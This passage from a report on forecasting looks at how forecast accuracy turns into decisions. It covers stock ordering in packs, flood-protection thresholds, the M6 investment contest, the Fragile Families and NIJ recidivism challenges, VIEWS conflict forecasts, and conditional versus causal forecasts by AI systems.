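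A correction is also specific to one version of a system. In the tests above, calibration changed when researchers changed the reasoning budget or left the probability out of the prompt, and a provider can replace the entire model overnight. After such a change, a user's old record still provides a reasonable first guess, but the user needs a new record of the system's forecasts and their outcomes on the questions they care about.

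## From accuracy to decisions: investment, stock control and public services

A more accurate forecast is useful only if it leads someone to make a better decision. Most forecasting contests have scored forecasts alone, so they can't show how often this happens. M6, held in 2022 and 2023, was the first M-competition to score decisions too, and teams' forecasting accuracy was almost unrelated to their investment results. In contests to predict re-arrest and children's life outcomes, the best entries were only modestly more accurate than simple baselines, though even a small improvement can be worth having.

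### Ordering stock in packs

Kolassa usually finds that better retail forecasts have surprisingly little effect on stock. Suppose a shop has none of a product left, will sell three units next week and can order only in packs of eight. A forecast of four is more accurate than a forecast of six, but the shop will order one pack either way. If it already has six units, it won't order any under either forecast.

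When a shop orders in packs, two forecasts lead to different orders only if they require different numbers of packs after subtracting existing stock. If a pack holds eight units and the shop has no stock, it orders one pack for a forecast of 8 and two for a forecast of 9. An error of one unit can therefore double the order, while a larger error, such as forecasting 2 instead of 7, doesn't change it.

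Kolassa looked at 929 products at a European retailer and found that only 18% came singly, while 41% came in packs of twelve. In the M5 data, he found that 88% to 97% of forecasts of the 97.5% quantile of daily sales, which a shop might use to set its safety stock, were for twelve units or fewer, depending on the method. The pack sizes and sales come from different retailers, so these figures illustrate how a better forecast might leave an order unchanged, but don't measure how often that happens. Accuracy matters more during promotions, when a forecast of 400 instead of 600 changes the order from 75 packs to 50.

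### When to act on a probability

Decisions about risk have a threshold too. Suppose protecting a warehouse from a flood costs C, and a flood would cost L if the warehouse were unprotected. Protecting it costs C whatever happens. Leaving it unprotected costs p × L on average, where p is the probability of a flood. The owner should therefore protect it when

p > C ÷ L

If protection costs 10 and a flood would cost 100, protection is worth buying when the probability of a flood is above 10%. If a system forecasts 5% when the true risk is 15%, an owner who relies on it will do nothing and face an expected loss of 15 instead of 10.

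A system can make this mistake even if it ranks risks perfectly. Suppose three warehouses have true flood risks of 3%, 15% and 24%, and the system gives 1%, 5% and 8%. The order is right, but every figure is below the threshold. An owner who trusts the system therefore protects none of them and expects to lose 42. Protecting the two at higher risk would cost 23 on average, and protecting all three, which requires no forecasts, would cost 30.

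Recalibration would solve the problem, since tripling each figure gives the true risk. The ranking alone would be enough if the owner had only one flood barrier and had to decide where to put it. Many public services are in that position because they have a fixed number of places and must decide who gets them.

Some calibration errors are harmless because they don't change the decision. If the system gives a risk of 40% and the true risk is 70%, the owner protects the warehouse either way. A buyer of the system should therefore check calibration near the risk level at which the owner would act, because an average over all forecasts can hide errors there. That threshold also depends on how well the protection works. If a barrier prevents only half the damage, the owner should buy it only when the risk is above 20%.

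### M6: forecasts and investments

*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a live contest on 50 American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like a single share. The contest ran for twelve four-week rounds, starting in March 2022. In each round, teams gave the probability that each asset's return would rank in the top fifth of the 100, the second fifth and so on. They also stated how much they would invest in each asset or bet against it.

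The forecasting baseline gave every asset a 20% chance of landing in each fifth. The investment baseline put equal amounts into all 100 assets. The organisers scored investments by return divided by volatility, so that teams could not win just by taking more risk.

Of the 163 teams that entered from the start, 38 (23%) beat the forecasting baseline and 47 (29%) beat the investment baseline. Eleven teams beat both, which is about the number expected if success at one task were unrelated to success at the other (38 × 47 ÷ 163 ≈ 11).

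The organisers report that forecast rank accounted for about 10% of the variation in investment rank (R-squared = 0.099). Among the 138 teams whose forecasts differed from the baseline, the correlation between forecast and investment scores was 0.04.

One reason is that the teams had little forecasting skill to use. The 38 that beat the baseline did so by less than 2.5%, and only three beat it in all twelve rounds. Even those 38 were overconfident, since outcomes they gave more than a 30% chance happened less often than they had predicted.

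Many teams also seem to have treated forecasting and investing as separate tasks. The contest offered prizes for each, so a team could win a forecasting prize without investing well. Makridakis and colleagues add that most teams took far more risk than their forecasts justified, which made luck a large part of their returns.

To find out what the forecasts could have achieved, the organisers built new portfolios from them using a model of investment risk. They then sorted the submissions into fifths by how accurate the forecasts had turned out to be. The figures are median investment scores, where higher is better:

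| Accuracy of the forecasts | Team's own portfolio | Portfolio rebuilt from its forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −1.4 | −3.2 |
| Second fifth | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Middle fifth | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Highest fifth | 2.5 | 3.3 |

Following good forecasts more closely improved results, and following bad ones more closely made results worse. Makridakis and colleagues conclude that even small gains in accuracy can be valuable to investors who manage risk properly. But they sorted the submissions after the returns were known, which a team can't do when it invests. The five figures average 0.3 for the teams' own portfolios and 0.1 for the rebuilt ones, so a team with no evidence that its forecasts were good had no reason to expect following them more closely to help.

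### Predicting children's lives

The 2017 Fragile Families Challenge asked researchers to use survey data from birth to age nine to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the children were 15. The outcomes included school grades, eviction and material hardship, such as going hungry or being unable to pay bills. The organisers scored predictions by comparing their squared error with the error from always predicting the average outcome.

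*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* puts the number of teams at 160. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the best scores were 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for a parent losing a job. A score of 0.23 means the typical error was about 12% smaller than it would be from predicting the average for everyone. The organisers' 2020 paper reported that the best entries did only modestly better than a regression using four variables chosen by an expert.

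Predictions from the same survey were also poor when researchers tried 484 outcomes instead of six. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median skill score was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the model they selected did no better than predicting the average.

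They also compared each selected model with a regression that used only one variable. The median gain in skill score was 0.01. The gain was about 0.3 for predicting height at age 15, but most of it disappeared when they added height at age nine to the regression.

Machine learning may still be useful in social services despite these results. Cantrell and colleagues had data on only 2,121 families and were predicting six years ahead, whereas many agencies need predictions only weeks or months ahead. More data may help, but asking the right question can help more. They cite a study of births and adoptions in which data from a small survey gave better predictions than a huge government register, largely because the survey data included whether people intended to have children.

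Some of the uncertainty may come from events that no earlier survey could record. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the same study to find out why their lives had been hard to predict.

Cantrell and colleagues used standard machine learning and say it is an open question how newer models would perform on this survey. There is little evidence on language models. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested whether a language model could help predict which defendants would reoffend. The model's predictions added nothing to the variables the researchers already had. But those variables predicted little either, so reoffending in that dataset may have been hard to predict.

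### Predicting re-arrest

In 2021 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US justice department, ran a contest on recidivism, or reoffending. Entrants estimated the chance that people on parole in Georgia would be arrested for a new crime in their first, second and third years after release. White, Applegarth and colleagues (2022), in *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, compare the winners with simple baselines, which used only the average re-arrest rate for people of the same sex, race or age group. The scores are Brier scores, so lower is better:

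| Group | Best simple baseline | Winner | Baseline's error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, year 1 | 0.190 | 0.172 | 10% |
| Women, year 2 | 0.145 | 0.120 | 18% |
| Women, year 3 | 0.128 | 0.114 | 11% |
| Men, year 1 | 0.210 | 0.190 | 10% |
| Men, year 2 | 0.186 | 0.154 | 17% |
| Men, year 3 | 0.162 | 0.146 | 9% |

These results look much more impressive against some baselines than others. In the third year, the winning forecasts for women had 54% less error than giving everyone a 50% chance, but the best simple baseline already had 49% less.

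The second-year gains probably overstate what a parole officer could achieve. From that round on, entrants received information about each person's supervision, such as the average number of delinquency reports per year. White and colleagues explain that these averages covered all three years, so entrants predicting the second year had some information from the third. The first-year results, which avoid this problem, showed a gain of about 10%.

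The differences among the leading entries were much smaller. Wheeler notes in *Variance of leaderboard metrics for competitions* that they often differed only in the fourth decimal place. An agency choosing among these models would have good reason to prefer one that was cheap and easy to explain.

The contest also gave prizes for fairness. The scoring treated anyone with a forecast of at least 50% as a predicted reoffender and penalised entries whose false alarm rates differed between Black and white people. The National Institute of Justice chose this measure because false alarms can lead to excessive supervision, which other research has linked to worse outcomes.

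The simple baselines never gave anyone a chance as high as 50%, so they raised no false alarms and received no penalty. They would also have been useless to an agency that acted only above 50%. Wheeler's team deliberately biased its forecasts to meet the fairness rule, and he estimates that this worsened its Brier score by only 0.001 to 0.002.

A threshold of 50% makes sense only if intervening costs half as much as the harm it would prevent. For a cheap service, such as help finding work, the threshold might be 10%. But 31% of the men were arrested again in their first year, so nearly all of them might qualify and the forecasts would change few decisions. The forecasts would matter most if the threshold were close to 31% and many people's predicted risks fell on either side of it.

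### Predicting deaths in war

The VIEWS project forecasts deaths in armed conflict, and organisations such as the United Nations use such forecasts for early warning. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that most models in the project's first contest did worse than a forecast of no change in the number of deaths.

In the project's data, 87% of monthly figures for countries are zero, so a forecaster who always predicts peace will usually be right. But the few exceptions matter most to a relief agency, and it can never get warning of a new war from a forecast of no change, however well that forecast scores.

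In the second contest, teams therefore had to forecast a full range of possible outcomes. A forecast average of 1.2 deaths could mean one or two deaths almost every month, or a 1% chance of 120 deaths, and an agency might prepare only for the second. Thirteen teams forecast monthly deaths from July 2024 to June 2025. The baselines included zero deaths everywhere, the last known figure and the spread of each country's figures over the previous twelve months. Hegre and colleagues published the methods and scoring rules as the forecast period began, so nobody could adjust them to suit the results.

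### Forecasting the effect of a decision

Officials often want to know what will happen if they adopt a policy. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if something else happens, while a causal forecast estimates how much a decision would change the outcome. A conditional forecast can give an outcome a higher probability if a policy is adopted, even when the policy itself makes that outcome less likely.

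Suppose a parole office sends its 100 highest-risk people to a training programme and does not send 100 low-risk people. Police later arrest 40 people from the first group and 20 from the second. Without the programme, they would have arrested 50 from the first group, so it prevented ten arrests. But an accurate forecast based on who attended would give a 40% chance of arrest for people in the programme and 20% for everyone else, which makes the programme look harmful.

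This also complicates recalibration. If a system correctly gives the first group a 50% risk without help, and the programme cuts that risk to 40%, the forecasts will look too high. An office that recalibrated them to 40% might then decide that these people no longer needed the programme.

Companies already sell conditional forecasts from AI systems. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand the conditional questions. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at this, but would not guess how they compared with an average smart person. The institute is preparing a benchmark that should give a better measure within months.

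One way to get a causal forecast is to ask for many conditional ones. In the parole example, a forecaster could compare high-risk people who join the programme with high-risk people who don't. Ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, though Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works. The method depends on including the right factors. It would also work poorly if the office had sent every high-risk person to the programme, because there would be nobody to compare them with.

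Causal forecasts are hard to score because nobody can observe what would have happened under a different decision. The institute is trying to solve this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it out many times, then compare the results with an AI system's forecasts. Alexander thinks the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting may be similar in the game and the real world. But the game has fixed, published rules, which should make the effects of a decision easier to work out. Success in Freeciv would therefore be weaker evidence for trusting policy forecasts than failure would be for distrusting them.

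### When an imperfect forecast is worth using

A forecast with very little skill can still improve decisions. About 6% of families in the Fragile Families data had been evicted. Suppose a model can pick out a tenth of families with a 15% risk, while the rest have a 5% risk. Its skill score would be only 0.016. Say that help costs 10 per family and always prevents an eviction that would otherwise cost 100. For 1,000 families:

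| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Help nobody | 6,000 |
| Help everyone | 10,000 |
| Help the 100 families at higher risk | 5,500 |

Using the model saves 500, even though 85 of the 100 families it picks out would not have been evicted even without help. That many false alarms may be acceptable for rent assistance, but not for taking children away from their parents, where each one does far more harm. The saving also depends on the help working. If it prevented only half of the evictions, the total cost of helping the 100 families would be 6,250, more than the cost of helping nobody.

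The case for using imperfect forecasts is strongest when someone has to make the decision anyway. A judge, for example, must either release a defendant before trial or keep them in jail, and either choice depends on a prediction. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) describes work by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who trained boosted trees on 758,027 New York City cases to predict missed court dates and new arrests. They found that these predictions could, in principle, reduce both crime and the number of people in jail compared with judges' decisions. Those gains might not be achieved in practice, because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, and judges may not follow the predictions.

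Investors don't have to rely on a forecast. They can spread their money equally, which beat most teams in the M6 competition. Similarly, Zillow could have bought fewer homes when prices became hard to predict. Relying on a weak forecast is harder to justify when there is a safe default.

Public agencies may not need a complicated model. *From Arraignment to Resolution* cites a 2023 study of defendants in Florida and Kentucky, in which simple models, some short enough to fit on one page, were as accurate as complex ones. The study also found that models for predicting reoffending often didn't transfer well between places, so an agency would need to retrain and test even a one-page model on its own cases.
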